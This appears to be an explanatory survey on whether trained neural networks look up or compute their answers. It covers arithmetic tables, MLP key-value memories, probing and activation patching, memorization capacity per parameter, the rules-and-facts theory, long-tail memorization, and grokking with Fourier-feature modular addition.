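# Lookup and computation in trained neural networks, and what they imply for predicting behavior

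## What it means for a network to look up or to compute an answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones, and nobody specifies how the network should get from input to output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights and learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. When such a model completes "347 + 285 =" with "632", its weights may store that particular sum, perhaps because it occurred in the training text. Or the model may carry out steps that would also give the right answer to sums that never occurred there.

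Lookup means producing an answer by retrieving a stored association between a particular input, or a narrow class of inputs, and its output. Computation means producing an answer through intermediate steps that many inputs share, including inputs absent from training. Both terms describe what happens inside a network once it has learned a task, whereas the more familiar terms, memorization and generalization, often describe tasks or test results. For example, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind defines a pure memorization task as one where past examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing the base rates of the answers. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for does not reveal which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

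In one sense everything a network does is computation, since it consists of multiplications and additions. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transformer, the standard design for language models, has no built-in lookup operation and has to "simulate retrieval through computation". Since lookup and computation use the same operations on the chip, the distinction between them has to concern how the weights organize those operations.

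### Adding two numbers below 1,000

A crude way to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999 is to look up the answer in a table with one entry for every ordered pair, or one million entries (1,000 × 1,000). The table stores each sum independently of the others. For example, the entry for 347 + 285, in row 347 and column 285, is 632.

The method taught in schools needs a much smaller table. It has an entry for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, and each entry holds a digit to write down and a carry to pass on. To add 347 and 285, we start in the ones column, where 7 and 5 with no carry give 2 and a carry of 1. In the tens column, 4 and 8 with a carry give 3 and a carry of 1, and in the hundreds column, 3 and 2 with a carry give 6, so the sum is 632. The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length, whereas a single table for adding ten-digit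 numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries.

The second method still uses a small table. IBM's 1620 computer worked in roughly this way. IBM (1965) described its addition as a "table look-up method" that applied to numbers of any length that fitted in memory. According to IBM's *Data Flow and Field Length Definition*, a page of the machine's manual, the addition table took up one hundred memory positions, with a flag on the digits that produce a carry, and altering those positions could make arithmetic go wrong. The 1620 looked up the answer for a single pair of digits, but it ran a procedure for a whole sum, because the entries it used also served many other sums. Whether it looked up or computed an answer therefore depends on the size of the piece being discussed, and a claim about a neural network also has to specify the piece.

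Heuristics fall between the million-entry table and the column method. They are stored partial rules that cover a region of inputs and narrow down the answer without fixing it. One might be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives a number ending in 2, and another that a number near 350 plus a number near 280 gives a number from 628 to 637. Neither gives the sum of 347 and 285, but together they leave only 632. Language has many similar cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" is right most of the time but exceptions such as "child" have to be memorized. The team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and includes many factual recall tasks in the category. It chose the task of recalling which sport an athlete plays because it seemed close to pure memorization, but even this task is not entirely pure, since some names give a clue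 to the sport.

Some evidence suggests that combining lookup with computation also improves performance. Cheng and colleagues started with a model made of many alternative sub-networks, only a few of which are active for each piece of text. They moved part of the idle capacity into an explicit table indexed by the last few pieces of text. With total size and the amount of computation fixed, prediction error was lowest when the table got about 20 to 25 percent of that capacity, and it rose again when the table got more. In a larger model, using such a table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 on BBH, a test of reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers no longer have to reassemble names and stock phrases. Because the designers built the table into this system, the result does not show how an ordinary network divides the work between lookup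 and computation.

### Four marks

The addition example suggests four ways to tell the modes apart. None of them is enough alone.

The most obvious criterion is size, meaning how much machinery the network uses relative to the number of inputs it covers. Using a million entries for a million sums indicates lookup, while using 200 for the same sums indicates a procedure. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) formalizes this idea by saying that a program P admits an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f is a chosen bound. In practice, researchers know the size of the network but not the size of the mechanism inside it, and a network with room for a million entries may be using 200. Size is also little help when there are few inputs, because the table may then be no larger than the procedure.

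A second sign of computation is that it produces intermediate values that affect the answer. Column addition produces carries, and changing a carry changes the answer in a way one can work out beforehand. The million-entry table has no carries. But an intermediate value can be present without helping to produce the answer. In a model that recalled athletes' sports, Google DeepMind found that features such as "the first name is George" persisted through to the output, although they explained little about how the model found the sport. Two lookups in a row also have an intermediate value, such as France when the first lookup goes from the Louvre to France and the second from France to Paris.

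A third sign that a network computes an answer is that it reuses the same parts for different inputs. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses a single addition module both for numbers and for months, as in working out that six months after August is February. There is no obvious reason for a store of separate answers to share a module this way. But reuse can mislead, because a network may also use the same parts to fetch many different stored facts. Reuse is evidence of computation only if the inputs share the step that determines the answer.

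The fourth mark is behavior on unseen inputs, especially out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. A procedure should still work on unseen inputs, whereas a lookup table has no entries for them. But a network may succeed on new inputs because its heuristics happen to work on them too, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the procedure. For example, a network that adds correctly might fail on long numbers only because it cannot keep track of so many digit positions.

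All four share a further difficulty. Google DeepMind observes that on any finite set of inputs, one can write each neuron, the basic unit of a network, as an exact lookup table that lists its output for each input, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. This is true even of networks that generalize well. Since a lookup description is always available, the useful question is whether there is also a shorter description that fits and covers inputs outside the set.

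### Why right answers do not settle the matter

Behavior is the easiest of the four to observe because it doesn't require looking inside the network. But for sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, the million-entry table and the column method give the same answer on every input, so testing all one million pairs would not show which method produced the answers.

Tests usually cover far less than that, which raises a second problem. The philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) retells the argument. Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is given 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" the person may always have meant a different function, "quus". The quus of x and y is x + y when both are below 57, and 5 in every other case. All the person's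 past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, and under quus the right answer is now 5. More past answers would not help, since the skeptic can move the cutoff beyond them. A number series can also fit more than one rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) describes a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111, because the child's rule is to list the roots of (x−1)(x−3)(x−5)(x−7)(x−111) = 0.

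Kripke's skeptic tries to show that there is no fact about what the person meant. For a network, a weaker conclusion is enough, and it is harder to dispute. If the network always picks its top-scoring output, its weights already determine what it will print for "68 + 57 =", but we can't tell what that is from a finite record of its outputs on other inputs.

The worry also applies to more realistic cases than a cutoff at 57. There are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that sums such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every column, make up 0.002 percent of them. A network that failed on exactly those sums would score 99.998 percent overall, and a random test of 1,000 sums would miss the defect about 98 times in 100.

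One could reply that quus is a silly hypothesis. Plus is simpler, and training does not pick at random among the rules that fit the data. The network's design and the training method give it an inductive bias, a tendency toward some rules over others, and perhaps that bias favors plus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and consider this reply among others. They ask where the bias comes from. A transformer can in principle run any computable procedure, so someone could program the rule into it, but that does not show that training on examples will find the rule. In their experiments, features that built in a helpful bias let models add somewhat longer numbers than they had trained on, but did not make addition reliable at every length.

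Barman and colleagues are also unsatisfied with the idea that a learner will converge on the right rule as examples accumulate. That idea assumes the rule stays the same for ever larger numbers, which is the point in dispute. Kripke's own solution was that a community's practice of correction determines which continuation counts as right. Barman and colleagues answer that a speaker can still be corrected, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of past judgments.

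This argument seems right, but it shows only that a good score cannot rule out something like quus, not that a trained network has learned something like it. Simplicity still gives some reason to predict which rule a network will learn, but "simple" has to mean easy for the weights to express, which need not match what is short to state in words. A rule that holds only up to the longest number in the training data sounds contrived in English but may be natural for a transformer. Finding out which rule a network has learned requires testing it on new kinds of input or examining its internals.

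### The parts of a transformer

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three questions about a system: what function it carries out, what representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical or software medium it runs in. Whether a network looks up or computes an answer is a question about its algorithm. To study it, researchers need a few terms for what lies between input and output.

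A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads from the vector at each token position and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the position after "347 + 285 =" can receive information about both numbers. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

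MLP layers matter most here, because many researchers describe them as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer turns its input vector x into

output = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

The learned vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are called "keys" and "values". The product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and f is a simple nonlinear function that typically suppresses poor matches. The output is a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced this interpretation of the transformer and conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and its value favors the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. A layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as the residual stream's vector has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse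 Autoencoders* (2025).

The formula holds whatever an MLP layer has learned, so it does not by itself show that the layer does lookup. Let f(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take two digits a and b. Then f(a + b − 9) − f(a + b − 10) equals 1 when the digits add up to 10 or more and 0 when they do not. Two key-value pairs can therefore compute the carry for all 100 pairs of digits. A layer that stored the carries one by one would need a key for each of the 45 digit pairs that produce a carry. The same formula describes both layers, which differ only in their keys and values.

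A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its behavior on a given task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers who report a circuit do not usually claim it is the smallest such subset.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a quantity from a network's activations, the values the network produces while processing an input. To look for the last digit of a sum, a researcher runs the model on many additions, records the activation vector at one place in the network, labels each vector with the correct digit, and trains the probe on part of the data. If the probe does well on the rest, the vectors contain the digit in some form. Davies and Khakzar review the main worry about probing, that a powerful enough probe can memorize which labels go with which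 vectors, whatever the model represents. Partly for this reason, many researchers use linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations.

Even an accurate linear probe shows only that information is present in a network. Barman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on addition and found that a probe could read the last digit of each operand with 87 and 98 percent accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 13 percent, little better than guessing. Additional training signals about numbers raised the accuracy for the sum's last digit to 85 percent, but the model still failed on longer numbers. So a network can contain a value that the right procedure would produce without being able to carry out that procedure in general.

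Activation patching tests whether an internal activation affects a model's output by replacing it with the activation from another input and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Repeating this for each layer shows where that information affects the answer. The choice of prompts determines which information the method locates. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show which layers carry information about the prompt's language.

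Researchers can use the method to test whether a model computes a carry when it adds. In 347 + 285 the ones column produces a carry, and in 342 + 285 it does not. Suppose a researcher believes that some activation holds this carry, and copies that activation from the second sum into the first. If the belief is right, the model should now print 622, which is the answer to neither sum but is what column addition gives for 347 + 285 without the carry from the ones column. A model that retrieved whole answers would have no such activation to copy.

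Patching can also mislead. Inserting activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which components are sufficient to restore the behavior, and doing the reverse shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behavior, disabling one may change little, so it will look unimportant. Real language models have such backups, which partly compensate for the disabled component. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that varying the method and the measure of success could lead to different conclusions. Patching results are established only for the kind of prompts tested, so untested inputs remain a problem, though a milder one.

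### Generalization, editing and evaluation

The difference matters for three questions about a network, the first of which is how well it will do on unfamiliar inputs. The million-entry table has no entry for 1,000 + 1, while the column method handles that sum as well as any other. How well a set of heuristics does depends on how far beyond familiar inputs each one applies.

The effect of editing the network also depends on which table it uses. Overwriting the entry for 347 + 285 in the large table changes only that answer, and even 285 + 347 stays the same. Overwriting the entry for 7, 5 and no carry in the small table makes at least 10,000 of the million sums wrong, and correcting a faulty entry there would fix as many.

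How far a test score generalizes depends on which method the network uses. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 randomly chosen sums below 1,000. If it uses the large table, the score estimates its coverage, the share of the inputs of interest for which it has a stored answer or a working procedure. Coverage of sums in that range is then very probably above 99.7 percent, but the score is no evidence about larger numbers. If the network uses the column method, it has almost certainly used all 200 entries in answering those sums, most of them many times, and the score is good evidence about sums of any length that the network can read and write.

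## When storing answers costs less than learning a rule: the theory

A network has a limited number of weights, and both stored answers and rules use some of them. One might expect a network to store answers when doing so takes fewer weights than learning a rule, or when no rule exists. Comparing the number of weights each needs requires a model of how weights can hold a table of answers.

### Many associations in one matrix

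The simplest such model is the linear associative memory, a single matrix W that turns each key vector kᵢ into its value vector vᵢ. A key might represent France and its value Paris. For F pairs, the matrix is a sum with one term per pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Each term vkᵀ is a grid of numbers, where the entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v times the b-th entry of k. Every pair therefore occupies the whole matrix, on top of all the others. Multiplying by the first key retrieves the first value, plus some of the rest:

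W k₁ = (k₁·k₁) v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂ + … + (k_F·k₁) v_F

If the keys have length 1, the first term is v₁. The remaining terms are interference. They are zero when all the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys, so a matrix with d² weights would hold only d pairs.

Nearly orthogonal keys allow many more pairs, because the network only has to score v₁ above every other candidate, not recover it exactly. A candidate's score is its dot product with the output. If all keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, two of them typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other pairs changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, and the signs are random, so F pairs change it by only about √F/d in total. That stays well below 1 until F approaches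 d². The highest-scoring of many wrong answers gets more interference than a typical one, which adds a logarithmic factor, so F log F has to stay below some fraction of d².

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts this fraction at one half when the keys and values are random and d is large. The derivation uses a simplified version of the storage problem that appears to be equally hard. If the logarithm is natural, a matrix with d = 1,000 could hold about 46,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal keys. Picking one answer out of F takes log₂ F bits, so the limit is about 0.7 bits per weight.

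Past the limit, the matrix begins to return wrong answers, which look like right ones because the top-scoring candidate is always a legitimate value. Looking up a key that was never stored also returns a legitimate value, so this kind of memory can't indicate that a key is missing unless something checks how high the top score is.

Whether a network can use a rule also depends on how its inputs are represented. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) trained MLP layers to output a number's remainder after division by 32. The rule is short, but each number was represented by a random vector, so the vector for 40 was unrelated to the vectors for 8 and 72, which leave the same remainder. A layer could only store the remainders one by one. The number of remainders it could store at 99 percent accuracy grew in proportion to its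 number of weights, as expected of a lookup table.

### Bits per parameter

To measure how much language models store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The working city followed from the employer, but the other attributes were random and independent, so no rule could predict them. The researchers knew how many values each attribute could take, so they could convert a model's accuracy into a minimum number of bits it must have stored. By this count, a person's attributes come to about 47 bits.

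After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (any adjustable value, mostly weights). This held across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. Even models without MLP layers came close, so facts can be stored elsewhere too. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. After further training, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

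"Enough training" meant about 1,000 exposures to each fact, though not always in the same words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the drop to a factor of 2. Two bits per parameter is therefore close to a ceiling for this kind of data, and a model trained on web text may not reach it.

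In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They distinguished what a model knows about its particular dataset from what it knows about the process that generated the data, and measured capacity on data that allowed only the first kind of knowledge. On ordinary text, models memorized until they reached capacity. On still larger datasets, they memorized particular examples less and began to generalize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which seems reasonable because the datasets and definitions differ.

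These figures give a rough size for the million-entry addition table. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,999 possible values, so each entry takes about 11 bits and the whole table about 11 million. That is 5.5 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or about 3 million at 3.6 bits. The 200-entry table for column addition is far smaller. Each entry holds a digit and a carry, which take 4.3 bits, so the whole table takes about 860 bits, as much as 79 entries in the large table. A network that only ever had to add 50 particular pairs could store the answers in fewer bits than the small table needs, even before counting the machinery that steps through the columns.

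A large model, however, has enough capacity to store even the full table. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, so the million sums would take up less than 0.1 percent of its capacity. Training data is a tighter constraint. At 1,000 exposures per entry, the model would have to see a billion worked sums to fill the table, and a model that had seen fewer would need some other way to get the missing ones right. No model could hold the table for ten-digit numbers.

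### MLP layers built to store facts

One way to learn how weights could achieve a measured capacity is to write down the weights of a fact-storing MLP layer directly, without training. Storing F facts with F possible answers takes at least F log₂ F bits, so if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as F log F. The obvious design gives each fact its own key-value pair and needs about d × F parameters, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For a million facts and d = 4,096, that is over 4 billion parameters, while the lower bound is about 20 million bits.

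Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reached the F log F rate in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* by compressing the answers. They give each answer a short code whose length grows with log F. The first part of the layer maps a key to its answer's code, and they set its weights by solving a set of linear equations for each position in the code. A final matrix expands the code into a full vector that scores highest for the right answer. The layer's size also depends on how easily the value vectors can be told apart, which the researchers measure with ρ. Tightly clustered values have a small ρ and need longer codes.

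Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reached the same rate with a design closer to the matrix W above. (A Hebbian memory is a sum of one term per pair, as W is.) Each hidden unit multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. The dot product between two hidden vectors is then approximately the square of the dot product between the original keys, and the approximation improves with the number of hidden units, m. Squaring leaves a perfect match at 1 but reduces an accidental similarity of 0.03 to about 0.001. The layer stores its facts with the hidden vectors as keys. Interference is now about √(F log F / (m × d)), so a wider layer can store more facts even when d stays the same.

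The table compares these results, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Parameters for F facts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any method (lower bound) | F log F | Fixed number of bits per parameter |
| One key-value pair per fact | d × F | Keys in no special alignment |
| Nichani and colleagues | F log¹² F | Keys and values in random directions |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² | Keys in no special alignment, ρ above 0 |
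| Garcia and colleagues | F log F | Keys and values in random directions |

The twelfth power in the table is what the researchers could prove, and their construction does better in practice. Even so, Garcia and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as their own best construction. Layers trained in the ordinary way needed fewer still, by a further factor of 6 to 10. The constructions show that MLP layers can store facts at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, but trained layers may store them differently.

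They also complicate the description of an MLP layer as a list of keys and values. In an efficient layer, each hidden unit helps store many facts, so examining units one at a time could miss a lookup table that the layer contains.

A layer inside a transformer must also handle inexact keys, because attention mixes in some material from the surrounding text, so the right answer must outscore the others by a clear margin. Dugan and colleagues observed that layers storing more facts for their size were harder for the rest of the transformer to use. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyzed the first steps of training on a task where the model must find one informative token in a sequence and recall its label. Training on short sequences could reach the best possible capacity with nearly the smallest possible dataset,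 but long sequences required either more parameters or more examples.

### Moving the table into the embeddings

All these constructions take the key vectors as given. A transformer also learns its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this allows a different arrangement. The setting has N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace and occupation, with one answer for each pair. A subject's embedding can contain all R of its answers, superimposed on one another. The MLP layer then only has to select the answer for the relation being asked about. An embedding of about 6R log N entries is enough, with an MLP layer whose width also grows only as R log N.

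The total number of parameters is about the same as before, because this moves the facts from the MLP layer to the embeddings. Doubling the number of subjects barely changes the size of the MLP layer, but each new subject adds its own embedding.

In experiments, ordinary training found solutions of this kind. The researchers then froze the MLP layer and replaced the subject embeddings with new ones that encoded entirely different facts, and the layer retrieved the new facts without retraining. The layer runs a procedure by the criterion of shared parts, but the network as a whole still looks up every answer. A researcher who examined only the MLP layer could easily misjudge where the answers come from.

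The result assumes that each subject has its own embedding and that there are far fewer relations than subjects. Chained questions, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, need more capacity. If the model must answer immediately, either each subject's embedding must hold the answers to every possible chain, about Rᵏ for k steps, or the MLP layer must be about N × R wide. With ten relations and three steps, each embedding would have to hold a thousand answers.

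### Rules and facts in the same network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a network that must both learn a rule and store exceptions to it. Each training input x is a random vector with d entries. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a "teacher" rule, the sign (+1 or −1) of w⋆·x for a fixed hidden vector w⋆. With probability ε, the label is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, representing a fact that no rule predicts. The training data does not mark which labels are random.

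Two errors measure success. The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher rule, and the memorization error is the share of coin-flip training examples for which the learner fails to return the given label. A learner that knew only the rule would have a memorization error of 50 percent, because half of the coin flips agree with the rule by chance. The training data are the same as in the textbook problem of learning from noisy labels, except that here the learner is also supposed to memorize the noisy labels.

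A linear classifier, which can only take a weighted sum of the inputs, cannot do well on both measures. Kernel regression can. It predicts a label by comparing an input with every training example, using a similarity function called a kernel, and adding up the results with learned weights. It is equivalent to an infinitely wide network with a random, fixed first layer. For the random inputs of this model, only two numbers about the kernel matter, and one can write it as

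K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is now the normalized dot product of the two inputs. Two different random inputs have a ρ of about 1/√d, so ρ² is close to zero. An input compared with itself has a ρ of 1. The squared term therefore responds to almost nothing except the exact training example, and works like a private table entry. The linear term changes smoothly across all inputs and carries the rule. The ratio μ₁/μ⋆ determines how the learner divides its capacity between the two.

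The other control is regularization, a penalty on large weights during training. With almost no penalty, any kernel with a squared term fits every fact perfectly. A larger penalty makes the learner give up the private entries first, which can improve the rule. When training minimizes squared error, the best of both is possible at one particular ratio,

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

which is about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. Above this ratio, the learner can still reach the same generalization error, but only with a penalty that makes it forget some facts. Below it, the learner stores all the facts and learns the rule less well.

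Memorizing the facts lowers accuracy on the rule only slightly in one case that Farné and colleagues calculated. With a tenth of the labels random and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best kernel recalled every fact and had a generalization error of 20.8 percent. The lowest error any method could achieve, even one that ignored the facts, was 20.1 percent. But the gap widens with more data, because halving the error takes about four times as many examples with these kernels and only twice as many with the best possible method. Nobody has shown whether some network can learn at the faster rate and also keep the facts.

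The researchers then used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They labeled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave random labels to photographs of cars, which made up a fifth of the training set. Kernels again showed a trade-off between telling cats from dogs and memorizing the car labels. Next, the researchers trained convolutional networks, a common design for images, on 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 of cars. They froze every layer but the last and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. With random, untrained features, the amount that worked best for telling cats from dogs left many of the car labels wrong. A trained two-layer network did better at both tasks, and with a four-layer network, the best setting for cats and dogs still got every car label right.

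So learned features can remove a conflict that fixed features have. But the experiment was easier than the theoretical model in one respect. All the facts concerned cars and the rule concerned cats and dogs, so a network could tell from a picture which kind of label to expect. Exceptions in language are often less distinct. For example, nothing about the verb "go" shows that its past tense, "went", is irregular. Farné and colleagues also caution that the experiment does not show that depth caused the improvement.

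### Rare cases and Feldman's argument

In the Rules-and-Facts model, remembering a random label never helps with a new input. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorizing labels does help for much real data, and that a learner may have to do so to generalize as well as possible. Feldman defines a learner as having memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the full dataset but probably would not have if the example had been left out. This definition covers only the effect of training on the example, so it doesn't specify how the weights store the label.

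Many datasets have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs, for example, will have a few common species and many rare ones, often with only one photograph each. Suppose that 20,000 species appear once each in a training set of 100,000 photographs, and that each makes up about one in 100,000 future photographs. Together, these species account for about a fifth of future photographs. If nothing about the common species helps to name the rare ones, a model can get the rare ones right only by memorizing the single example of each.

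Some of the single examples will be mislabeled or too odd to be useful again. The survey *SoK* (2023) stresses that during training these are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. A learner therefore can't memorize only the useful ones. Memorizing a useless example does little harm as long as its label affects only inputs very close to it, so the best policy is to memorize both kinds.

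Each memorized example extends the model's coverage by one small group. The argument holds only if there are enough rare groups to matter and no shared rule covers them. A rare sum such as 613 + 48 meets the second condition only for a network that has not learned to add. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and language support the theory, but it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets, and memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) suggest in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a model may also be able to combine things it memorized separately, so a stored answer could help with inputs far from the example it came from.

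### Differences from large language models

Most of these models treat facts as independent, but real facts are not. A person's birthplace is a good clue to their native language, for example, so a network can save space by storing that link and the exceptions to it. The Rules-and-Facts model has no such heuristics, because each label either follows the rule completely or is random. Its teacher rule is also a single weighted sum, with no intermediate step like the carry in addition. The model shows that one network can hold both a rule and a lookup table, but it gives little evidence about when a network will learn a procedure with several steps.

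The theory also assumes that the lookup receives a ready-made key. In a language model, the name of a person or place often spans several tokens, and questions about it can be phrased in many ways. Earlier layers have to turn all of these into similar vectors before a matrix like W can retrieve an answer. They do this with a procedure shared by many inputs, and the parameter counts for fact-storing MLP layers don't include the parameters this requires.

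Finally, the number of bits or parameters a solution needs may not determine whether training finds it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. It may reach a table of stored answers long before it reaches a more compact rule, or it may never reach the rule. Experiments with small networks test this directly, because researchers can follow the whole course of training.

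## Small networks trained from scratch: memorizing first, finding the rule later

Many of these experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus p, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. The table of all sums modulo p has only p² entries, so researchers can train a small network on some of them and test it on all the others. A network that has only stored its training examples should do little better than guessing on those it hasn't seen.

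### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that, say, 12 comes after 11. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all its training examples right. Its accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps, then climbed until it was almost perfect after close to a million. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. Someone who tested the network at step 50,000 would probably have concluded that it could only memorize.

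The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table took 40 to 50 percent longer to generalize for each 1 percent reduction in data. With much larger training sets, accuracy on new examples rose almost together with accuracy on the training examples. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training method.

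A rule with a short formula can still be hard for training to find. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network failed to generalize within the training limit even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer to find out what a network has learned by the end of grokking. The transformer was trained to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it performs addition as rotation.

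The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Such representations are called Fourier features. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the wraparound. The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, so it combines them with the standard trigonometric identities. Writing w for 2πk/p, these are

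cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers carry out this step approximately. The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The result is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. Adding up the results for all the frequencies gives the candidate's score:

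score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the number 5 sits at about 257 degrees on the k = 1 circle and 4 sits at about 206 degrees. The two angles add up to about 463 degrees, a full turn plus 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. The candidates score as follows with the frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
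| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The waves all peak together only at the right answer. With k = 1 alone, 2 would still score highest, but 1 and 3 would be close, at 0.62. For p = 113, the neighbors of the right answer would score 0.998, so a single slow wave would barely distinguish them from it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each one narrows down the answer, much as a heuristic does, and the five together determine it.

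Three results support this description. The formula for the score, with a suitable weight for each frequency, explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's real scores. When the researchers removed the sine and cosine directions of the five frequencies from the MLP layer's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing. When they removed everything except those directions, its loss (the error that training minimizes) fell by half, so the rest of the layer's output was, if anything, making the network's predictions worse.

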